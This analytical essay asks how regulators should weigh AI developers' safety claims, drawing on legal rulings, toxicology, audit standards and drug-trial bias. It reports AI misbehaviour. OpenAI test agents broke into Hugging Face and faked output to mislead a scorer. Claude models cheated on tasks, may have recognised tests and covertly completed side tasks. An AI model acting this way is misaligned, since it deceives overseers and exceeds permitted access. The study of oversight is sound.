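Some American trial judges told jurors to automatically discount testimony from witnesses with a stake in the case, and appeal courts stopped them. In *Mariner v. Pettibone* (1861), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, the two parties had contradicted each other, and the trial judge told jurors that both accounts carried equal weight, so they could not find any fact without other testimony. The higher court thought this almost absurd, because a clear and consistent account would count for nothing whenever the opponent was reckless enough to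 deny it. An AI regulator that discounted evidence from developers and their critics by the same fixed amount could make a similar mistake.

An Illinois appeal court addressed a discount more directly in *Estate of James Douglass v. James Fullerton* (1880). The trial judge had told jurors that an interest in the outcome "always detracts from the credibility of a witness". The appeal court held that it does not necessarily do so, but that jurors may take it into account. It also rejected the judge's statement that testimony against a witness's own interest deserves greater weight. That part of the ruling counts against discounting only favourable results.

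The Illinois Supreme Court's *The North Chicago Street Railroad Company v. Rosalie J. Anderson* (1898) concerned a woman who had won $10,000 for injuries in a streetcar accident. The company argued that jurors could discard her testimony because she had a stake in the outcome. The court said that they had to consider it, but could then give it "much, little or no weight".

Even a mild generalisation about interested witnesses could lead a higher court to reverse a conviction. In *Holmes v. State* (1909), a man convicted of assault had testified that he struck in self-defence. The trial judge told the jurors that, as a general rule, an interested witness is less honest, candid and fair than a disinterested one, but left them to decide how much weight to give the testimony. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of that generalisation. It approved the judge's next instruction,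 which told jurors that they could consider the defendant's interest along with everything else.

The principle is still in force. In *Lawrence v. Oregon State Fair Council* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2024), a man who had slipped on wet bleachers wanted to testify, along with his relatives, that a girl had fallen on them at about the same time. The trial judge excluded this testimony as "self-serving" but offered to consider independent evidence of the girl's fall, in effect requiring a second source. The appeals court ordered the case reheard, holding that a statement is not unreliable merely because it helps the person making it, and that the jury should have decided how much weight to give the testimony.

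None of these courts treated interest as irrelevant. In *West Chicago Street Railroad v. Dougherty* (1897), the Illinois Supreme Court overturned a verdict because the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that they could consider the plaintiff's interest. The Illinois Appellate Court added in *Rose v. Chicago City Railway Co* (1916) that nobody has to accept an interested witness's inherently improbable story, even if no one contradicts it.

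The rulings also leave open the main factual question, whether interested witnesses are less honest on average. In *Williams v. John Davis Co* (1894), the Illinois Appellate Court condemned an instruction almost identical to the one in Nebraska, but it declined to discuss that question and held only that the law contains no rule that such witnesses are less honest. A regulator with good data on developers' past errors could accept all these decisions and still use the data as a starting point.

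### A quality rule that favours industry

Rules about evidence can favor the companies that supply it. In 1997 Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF proposed sorting toxicology studies into four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable, for reports with too little detail to judge. European chemicals regulators came to rely heavily on these Klimisch scores. A study usually gets the top score by following an official test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on planning, record-keeping and inspection.

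Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules were introduced after American investigators found in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many manufacturers, had fabricated results. GLP makes fabrication harder because inspectors can trace reported results to the original records. But good records do not make a test sensitive enough to detect harm. Manufacturers routinely pay for GLP studies because regulators demand them, while universities rarely fund them. A rule that gives GLP studies more weight can therefore routinely rank industry's studies above academic ones, even if funding is not one of its criteria. Twining sees a similar danger in the stricter forms of evidence-based medicine, which rank whole classes of evidence in advance.

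The dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, shows how much can depend on which evidence reviewers consider. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. IARC considered only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also had the manufacturers' unpublished studies. EFSA also assessed glyphosate itself, whereas IARC looked at the commercial products that contain it as well.

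Benbrook (2019) compared IARC's evidence on genetic damage with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which found damage. Manufacturers may have chosen tests that were unlikely to find a problem, but academics may also have been more willing to publish positive results, and many of them tested commercial products rather than glyphosate alone. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing over herbicides, so a rule that discounts evidence because of who paid for it would also discount his comparison, even though readers can check his count against the agencies' own tables.

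A blanket rule against industry evidence would also have weakened the argument that glyphosate is dangerous. IARC's main evidence of cancer in animals included two mouse studies that manufacturers had commissioned, in which certain tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA discounted such findings partly because they appeared at very high doses and fell within the range seen in untreated mice. An assessor deciding which agency was right has to examine doses, tumour rates and statistical methods. Knowing who paid for the studies doesn't help, because both agencies were interpreting industry data.

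### Cost, inconsistency and persuasion

Glyphosate also illustrates critics' objections to case-by-case judgment. Two expert bodies examined the evidence at length and reached opposite conclusions. The European review took more than three years from the manufacturers' application to EFSA's conclusion, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

The table shows how accurately an assessor has to tell apart the careful and careless developers described earlier. It assumes that the two types are equally common, that each developer has reported a pass, and that the assessor is equally good at recognising both types.

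| How often the assessor classifies a test correctly | Chance the model is unsafe if the assessor calls the test careful | Chance the model is unsafe if the assessor calls the test careless |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 80% of the time | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 75% of the time | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 50% of the time (guessing) | 7.3% | 7.3% |

With a 5% limit, an assessor's approval is worth relying on only if the assessor is right at least 75% of the time. Even if two assessors were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, they would disagree on 32% of tests, so a developer's result would depend a good deal on which assessor read its report.

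Persuasion makes matters worse because it affects careful and careless developers unequally. If the assessor still recognises 80% of careful tests but careless developers persuade it to approve half of theirs, a model whose test it approves has a 6.3% chance of being unsafe. That is above the limit and only slightly better than guessing.

Some evidence suggests that applicants influence assessors in this way. For the European review, the German authorities wrote the first assessment of the manufacturers' application. In a 2019 analysis for members of the European Parliament, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden reported that about half the text in the chapters on published health studies came from the application without proper attribution. Those chapters included the manufacturers' reasons for dismissing independent studies. The German risk assessment institute denied plagiarism and said that assessors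 normally adopt an applicant's text where they agree with it. That may be true, but readers could not easily tell where the institute had formed its own view.

Supporters of case-by-case assessment answer that most of these problems come from unstructured judgment. With a checklist, every assessor asks the same questions of every report, whether or not the result is welcome. For an AI safety test, the questions might include whether the developer fixed the pass mark in advance, how many runs it made, and whether it tested the version it plans to sell. An assessor using such a checklist on Anthropic's simulated influence campaign would have asked about the pass mark even if the model had scored low. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting checklist for developers' chemical and biological tests.

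Toxicologists have tried replacing Klimisch scores with a more detailed method called CRED. It assesses studies of harm to aquatic life against 20 criteria for reliability and 13 for relevance, with guidance on each. In a comparison of the two methods (Kase et al., 2016), 75 risk assessors from 12 countries found CRED more consistent, less dependent on expert judgment, and practical in the time it took. These findings rest partly on the assessors' own impressions and do not establish that CRED gives correct answers more often. A checklist can also become a fixed rule if assessors start counting the criteria a study meets, so it needs to allow one fatal flaw to outweigh many good features.

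If officials must publish their reasons for giving a test full weight, they will find it harder to give in to private pressure, and outsiders can point out mistakes. A register of these decisions, like the record Bentham wanted, would also give regulators the wider view that German bank supervisors lacked. However, AI regulators will often have no equivalent of loan defaults to show which models were unsafe.

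Checklists and published reasons also work only on what the assessor can see. In 2000 three scientists from outside Monsanto, the original manufacturer of glyphosate, published a review that found the chemical safe, and other researchers and regulators cited it for years. Emails that emerged in lawsuits against Monsanto later suggested that its employees had helped write the review without credit. The journal retracted it in 2025.

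## The case for weighting evidence by how far it has been checked

Even a careful reader of the glyphosate review could not have detected Monsanto's role in it, because the evidence was in the company's emails. Supporters of the third approach conclude that assessors should worry less about who makes a claim and more about whether outsiders have checked it. They would give little weight to a developer's unsupported statement that its model passed a safety test, but much more if an outsider had reproduced the result.

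The main advantage of this approach is that checking makes the assessor's opinion of the developer matter less. Suppose some developers' reports are worthless, meaning they would show a pass whatever the model did. A trusting assessor thinks 20% of reports are worthless, and a sceptical one thinks 50% are. (Financial auditors argue over a similar choice between neutrality and presumptive doubt, the assumption that management may be dishonest to some degree.) Both start with the usual 20% chance that the model is unsafe, and both know the test itself is sound. An inspection of the records exposes three-quarters of worthless reports, and a partial re-run of the test exposes four-fifths of those the inspection missed. The table shows each assessor's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe if no check finds anything wrong.

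| What outsiders have checked | Trusting assessor | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| The test records | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| The records and a partial re-run | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| A full repeat of the test | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The assessors' estimates start almost six percentage points apart, and two checks bring them within one point without either assessor having to change their mind about the company's honesty. Under a 5% limit, the trusting assessor would approve the model after the inspection and the sceptical one after the partial re-run.

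### How financial auditors treat a company's word

Financial auditors face much the same problem as AI assessors, since the company that prepares the accounts gains from making them look good. The international standard on audit evidence is ISA 500. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, has a closely matching standard, ASA 500, with five generalisations about reliability. Evidence is more reliable when:

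- it comes from an independent source outside the company
- the company has effective controls over how it produces and keeps the information
- the auditor obtains it directly, for instance by watching a procedure instead of asking about it
- it is in documentary form, such as minutes written at the time of a meeting
- it is an original document, not a copy

Most of these carry over easily to AI. An assessor's own test run is better evidence than a developer's description of one, and the raw log of a test is better than a chart in a system card.

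The AUASB warns that all five have important exceptions. An independent source may not know enough, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. The American standard, AS 1105, accounts for the first exception by favouring independent sources only if they are knowledgeable. That condition matters for AI because getting a model to perform at its best takes skill. An inexperienced outside tester may miss a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff would have found.

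Under ASA 500, staff's answers to an auditor's questions ordinarily can't establish on their own that an account is free of serious error or that a control works. Under ISA 580, even reliable written representations from management don't reduce the other evidence the auditor needs. They are still useful because they commit management to specific statements. The AUASB counts a refusal to sign one as evidence in itself. ISA 580 requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion on the accounts if management won't confirm that it has provided all the relevant information.

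Auditors need to take care with outside evidence that reaches them through the company. If a company downloads a bank statement and forwards it to the auditor, someone could have altered it first. Until recently, American standards did not specify what auditors should do about such information in electronic form, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The Board, which sets standards for audits of American listed companies, added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to cover this. Auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must then either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over it. The Board set the amendments to apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

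System cards often contain evidence of this type. A developer may hire outside specialists to test a model and then summarise their findings in a paragraph. The findings are independent, but the developer chose which ones to include and how to word them. An assessor applying the logic of .10A would ask the specialists for their full report and compare it with the summary.

Where an auditor should start also depends on the kind of error they are looking for. To find out whether a company has overstated its debts, an auditor can examine the debts in its books. But this won't reveal debts that the company left out. For those, the AUASB suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices and statements from suppliers. Similarly, an assessor who reproduced every test in a system card could catch false results, but would not discover a test that the developer ran and did not report. To find one,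 the assessor would have to start from something that every test leaves behind, such as records of computer use.

Auditors need more persuasive evidence for riskier matters. In ASA 505, its standard on external confirmations, the AUASB suggests that they respond to higher risk by getting more evidence directly from third parties or from several independent sources. Under ASA 500, a larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality.

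ISA 500 may change. In 2022, the international board responsible for it proposed a revision under which auditors would consider attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, bias and credibility. The board later merged this work into a wider project on how auditors respond to risk, and auditors still use the existing text.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI companies in January 2026. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be and what access and checking that confidence requires. The costs are their own rough estimates.

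| Level | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Predicted readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors run their own tests on several versions of one system, read the company's representations and interview key staff. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
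| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months. Auditors get partial access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety cases and records of decisions. They reproduce a sample of the company's tests. | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
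| AAL-3 (high) | Years. Auditors get full access to all models and can examine any decision. They monitor computer use continuously. | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Deception that compromises the monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, inspect hardware and make unannounced visits. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

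Auditors rely less on the company's statements at each higher level. At AAL-1 they largely accept those statements. At AAL-2 they use company documents to save time but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. At AAL-3 they need to assume only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to give reliable conclusions even about a well-funded company that is trying hard to cheat.

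A regulator can therefore use an audit's level to see which of the earlier distortions the audit could have missed. Selective reporting becomes detectable at AAL-2, but sophisticated fabrication may go undetected until AAL-3 or AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new types of cyberattack. That is much weaker than a finding that the model can't help. The researchers acknowledge that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit.

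The levels also cover the company as a whole. Testing a well-guarded product would not reveal whether its developer stores the model where thieves could copy it and run it without safeguards.

By late 2026 AAL-2 exists only in part. METR's eleven-week assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but did not examine whether the company's safety practices worked. Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, and California only created its designation for verification organisations in September. Brundage and colleagues were uncertain about their dates for the two highest levels, which depend on large investments starting soon.

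### What METR checked at Anthropic

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of verification at the lower levels. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, an internal review and other private material, and METR broadly agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

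METR began by asking for something close to a written representation. It listed the assumptions its conclusion would rest on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Among the assumptions were that the company had not trained the model to silently hide a relevant dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, which would make it harder for the company to coordinate a false account. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak support for a long list of assumptions.

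Asking for more detail was more useful. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might learn to hide them. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not suggest that anyone had lied, but a cooperative company had still given its reviewer an answer on an important point that did not hold up under questioning.

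METR took other things on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models. It could not directly verify these estimates, although they affected its view of what the model could do. The public could read the list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, so it had to take more on trust than METR did.

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that it removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR also drew on its own tests, in which it had found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model,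 though it had used a different set-up and detection method for each model.

METR objected to Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the system card, three had at first thought this likely and two thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It recommended replacing the survey with tests that could set a more rigorous limit on what the model can do.

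Checking one claim can change the weight of others, as one of METR's smaller adjustments shows. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task while doing ordinary work. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A regulator that discounted only favourable results would have had no reason to respond to the mistake, because it had made the model look more dangerous.

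METR also withdrew several objections after Anthropic gave it private explanations. For instance, it had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and it dropped the point once Anthropic told it the cause. Readers can see that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't judge it themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, an arrangement METR said it wanted to end.

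Anthropic revised its report in early March in response to METR's draft. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR now agreed outright with the first of Anthropic's four main claims, that its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR still had two major disagreements, one about the survey and related evidence on abilities and the other about whether the model could recognise tests.

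METR (2026) published both versions of the review on 12 March so that outsiders could compare its verdict before and after the changes. METR (2026) did the same in May for its review of Anthropic's arguments about automated research, and recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the company's text as METR first received it. That advice also makes sense for regulators, because the quality of a developer's first draft is some guide to how much to trust its next report, and a corrected version hides that quality.

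### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another AI safety group, Redwood Research, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work over three visits. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised, along with transcripts of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents.

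The investigators' most useful check tested whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had taken part in less obvious ways. After the investigators noted this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though gaps within transcripts reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%.

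The investigators started from the messages and looked for transcripts that ought to exist, rather than checking the transcripts OpenAI had provided. Auditors work in the same direction when they look for unrecorded debts. The parallel is imperfect because the messages also came from OpenAI, while an auditor can get a supplier's statement from the supplier.

For other points, the investigators relied on OpenAI's word. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. It also stated that the main model involved was a research model not intended for production. The investigators could not test that model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

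The investigation exposed two problems that auditing standards for accounts don't anticipate. First, the agents had tampered with the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output they had inserted while testing ways to mislead an automated scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. An original record is normally strong evidence, but it is much weaker when the system under investigation was able to edit it.

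Second, there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reported that its AI assistants made errors and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and it could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading. Much of the evidence METR gathered had therefore passed through OpenAI's own product, even though evidence an auditor gathers directly is supposed to be better than evidence from the company.

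OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report other than the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The agreed scope of METR's investigation covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the planned fixes would help. A regulator could therefore give a lot of weight to METR's account of how the agents cooperated, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether OpenAI had since made its systems safe.

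### Access, time and secrecy

Critics of this approach can point out that the developer decides how much an outsider gets to check. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one. But a company may have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk of leaking a model or breaking privacy law, so someone has to settle disputes over which reasons are adequate.

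Secure computing environments could make some refusals unnecessary by letting auditors test a model without copying it or showing the developer the tests. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Time is a harder problem. METR's review of Opus 4.6 took about a month, and by the end the public had been using the model for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use and the lack of major incidents. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence. Incident investigations can take even longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, although a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

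An audit can also go out of date, since developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat the conclusion as expired when one of them stops being true. Auditors could periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, review major releases as they happen, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically. An assessor would then have to check only what had changed in a new release. This saves the most time when the changes are small, but METR doubted that the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was small enough for the older model's behaviour to offer much reassurance about the newer one.

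Secrecy is a greater problem for the public than for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a shortened or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could examine the private explanations that led an auditor to drop an objection, and could repeat some of the auditor's work.

Some claims will still go unchecked because an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a regulator will have to decide which claims matter most. A good place to start is with those that would change its decision if they were false. METR asked Anthropic to identify such claims in its 2025 report, because the company had presented many types of evidence without making clear which ones its argument depended on.

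### Claims that nobody can check yet

A more basic limit is that repeating a test doesn't improve it. If the test misses half of all unsafe models, an outsider who repeats it will miss the same ones, and the chance that the model under review is unsafe may stay close to 11.6%. The full repeat in the first table lowered both assessors' estimates to 2.6% only because they already knew the test was sound.

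METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over what the company's test results showed, and it did not accuse the company of misreporting them. It suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell when it was in an artificial test and might behave differently in real use. METR therefore recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's assessment. Repeating Anthropic's tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results without resolving this doubt, and more access to the same evidence would not necessarily have resolved it either.

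Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. A developer may say that it has no undisclosed training runs, but auditors would need a reliable account of its computer use to confirm this, and Brundage and colleagues don't expect that below AAL-3. Promises about future conduct, such as a commitment to stop a release if a danger appears, can't be checked in advance. Financial auditors face similar claims when the value of an asset depends on what management plans to do with it. The AUASB advises them to look at whether management carried out its past plans, why it chose this one, and whether it can follow through. This advice is useful, but applying it takes judgment.

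Developers can make some claims easier to check. METR recommended that Anthropic predict which long tasks its model could and could not complete, because outsiders could disprove such predictions. It also suggested testing the company's monitoring systems on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Such tests would make it possible to interpret figures like Anthropic's one blocked action in 47,000.

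Supporters of verification still have to decide how much weight "little" means for claims that remain unchecked. Giving those claims no weight would bring back the rule of exclusion and discard useful evidence, such as Anthropic's estimates of training computation, which METR could not verify but still found relevant. The two assessors at the start had the same problem. Before anyone checked the report, one put the chance that the model was unsafe at 6.8% and the other at 12.4%, and the idea of verification gives no way to tell whose estimate was closer.

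A regulator could apply a fixed discount to unchecked claims, perhaps a smaller one at each higher assurance level. Or it could let assessors judge each unchecked claim on its details, as METR did when it relied partly on its experience with earlier models. A fixed discount will work well only if the errors in developers' unchecked claims are regular enough for one number to correct them.

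## Is developers' bias regular enough to correct by rule?

A fixed discount works only if developers' bias always runs in the same direction and is about the same size across developers and claims. The direction matters because a discount can only lower the weight of a favourable result. If a developer tended to exaggerate its models' dangers, a pass it reported would deserve more weight than usual, and the discount would make the regulator's estimate less accurate.

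The size of the bias matters because the regulator has to choose a single value of k, the power in the discount formula. Suppose the right value is ¾ for half of all developers and ¼ for the other half. With k set at ½, the regulator would put the chance that a model is unsafe at 7.5% after every reported pass, when it should be 4.4% for the first group and 12.5% for the second. The German banks' bias kept the same direction but varied in size, and was far larger for the borrowers that looked safest.

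Medical researchers have measured drug companies' bias over enough cases to judge how regular it is, but nobody has done the same for AI developers, so we don't know whether their bias is any more regular.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Companies fund about 40% of clinical trials and 69% of drug trials, according to *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019). That leaves enough independent trials for a comparison. The largest such comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored trials of drugs or medical devices with other trials. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry,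 and the Body of Medical Science*.

The reviewers reported most of their findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in sponsored trials as in others.

| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
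| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the trial's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The direction is clear for efficacy and for overall conclusions. The finding on harms is the most relevant to an AI safety regulator, but it is far weaker. It comes from four papers, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low in quality. The confidence interval is so wide that sponsored trials could be less likely than other trials to report reassuring results, or almost three times as likely.

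Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they hid the assignments in advance, how well they followed patients up or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklist for rating trials doesn't capture whatever biases the results.

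Some of the tilt may come from decisions that such a checklist barely covers, like what to compare the drug with. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* summarises a survey of trials in three leading medical journals. The survey found that company-funded trials were more often blinded and more likely to post their results in a public registry, but also had smaller samples and more often compared the drug with a placebo. Even a flawless placebo trial can leave a doctor unsure whether the new drug works better than the old one.

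The review's more serious gap, for anyone setting a discount, is that it measured how often sponsored trials were favourable, not how much they exaggerated. Nineteen of the papers reported the size of drugs' effects, but the reviewers could not pool these figures because the papers reported their data differently and the results varied too much.

Frequency alone does not determine the discount. Suppose half of all drugs work, and that an independent trial favours 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Independent trials would then favour the drug 50% of the time, and a favourable result would have a likelihood ratio of 4. A risk ratio of 1.27 implies that sponsored trials favour the drug 63.5% of the time, which could happen in two very different ways:

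- Companies may run equally honest trials but on better drugs. If 72.5% of the drugs they test work, 63.5% of their trials will be favourable. The likelihood ratio is still 4, and the right value of k is 1, meaning no discount.
- Companies may test the same mix of drugs but get favourable results for 47% of those that don't work. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.7, and the right value of k is about 0.38, a heavier discount than ½.

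Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these explanations by comparing psychiatric drug trials that tested exactly the same drugs but differed in whether a given drug's maker was the sponsor. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker had paid for the trial. Better drugs cannot explain this difference, because the drugs were the same. Measurable features of the trials did not explain it either, but publication bias (the tendency for unfavourable trials to stay unpublished) was an important factor.

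The effect of sponsorship is inconsistent even within psychiatry. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* cites an earlier review of trials comparing newer antipsychotics with each other, in which the funder's drug came out ahead in nine studies out of ten, so companies selling rival drugs each had trials that favoured their own. A 2024 analysis, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, found an average sponsor advantage of zero in blinded trials, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04 standard deviations. In open trials, where people knew which drug each patient was taking, the estimate was 0.27, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.62, so chance could explain it. The earlier review counted how often the funder's drug came out ahead, while the 2024 analysis measured by how much, which may explain part of the disagreement.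 Even so, a regulator who based a correction on one of these results would have chosen badly by the standard of the other.

How much a company is involved seems to matter too. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry alone funded and 80% of those with mixed funding. Widely cited trials are not typical, since doctors have more reason to cite a success. But the difference suggests that a single category of "industry evidence" is too broad even in medicine.

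### The dispute over a funding item

Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial on a standard list of possible sources of bias. In 2013 Lisa Bero, a co-author of the sponsorship review, argued for adding the trial's funding source to the list, and the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued against it. Both were experts in rating medical evidence and accepted that industry funding causes problems, but they disagreed on much the same question as whether to apply a fixed discount to developers' evidence or assess it case by case.

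Bero's case was mainly empirical. Reviewers had observed a bias related to funding that the existing items did not capture. She said her opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. She also did not accept that a funding item would count the same problem twice, because sources of bias can overlap. She added that the bias may be present even when companies have funded every study on a question, leaving reviewers with no independent studies to reveal it.

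Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud in company trials. He attributed the problems to unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator. Rating a published trial as biased because its sponsor hid a different trial misplaces the fault. He gave the example of the influenza drug Tamiflu. Each published trial might be accurate, but a review combining them could still be misleading because it almost certainly lacked the negative trials.

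His other main example was the painkiller Vioxx. In 2000 its manufacturer, Merck, funded a large trial comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and Merck went on promoting Vioxx as safe for the heart until it withdrew the drug in 2004, by which time an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Of the trial's 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Sterne argued that the danger was visible in the published results all along. The company's interpretation deserved suspicion, but a reader who gave the whole trial less weight because of its funding would also have given less weight to the evidence of danger.

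Sterne proposed instead that reviewers report conflicts of interest prominently, search harder for missing results when a company had funded most of the evidence, and compare all the available treatments with each other. Bero could answer that even a hard search will miss some of what companies hide, and that the remaining bias still needs a correction.

Cochrane's reviewers have not treated industry funding consistently. Lundh and Hróbjartsson cite a study of 151 Cochrane reviews in which only 46 stated who had funded the trials. In another sample, roughly three in ten reviews counted funding as a source of bias, against the instructions in Cochrane's handbook. They also compared two reviews of antidepressant trials. One found that funding made no substantial difference to patients' response, though it had few independent trials, and rated the evidence for several of the drugs as moderately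 reliable. The other rated every industry trial as being at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low in quality. Both teams were reading much the same kind of trial, so the choice of rule greatly affected the verdict.

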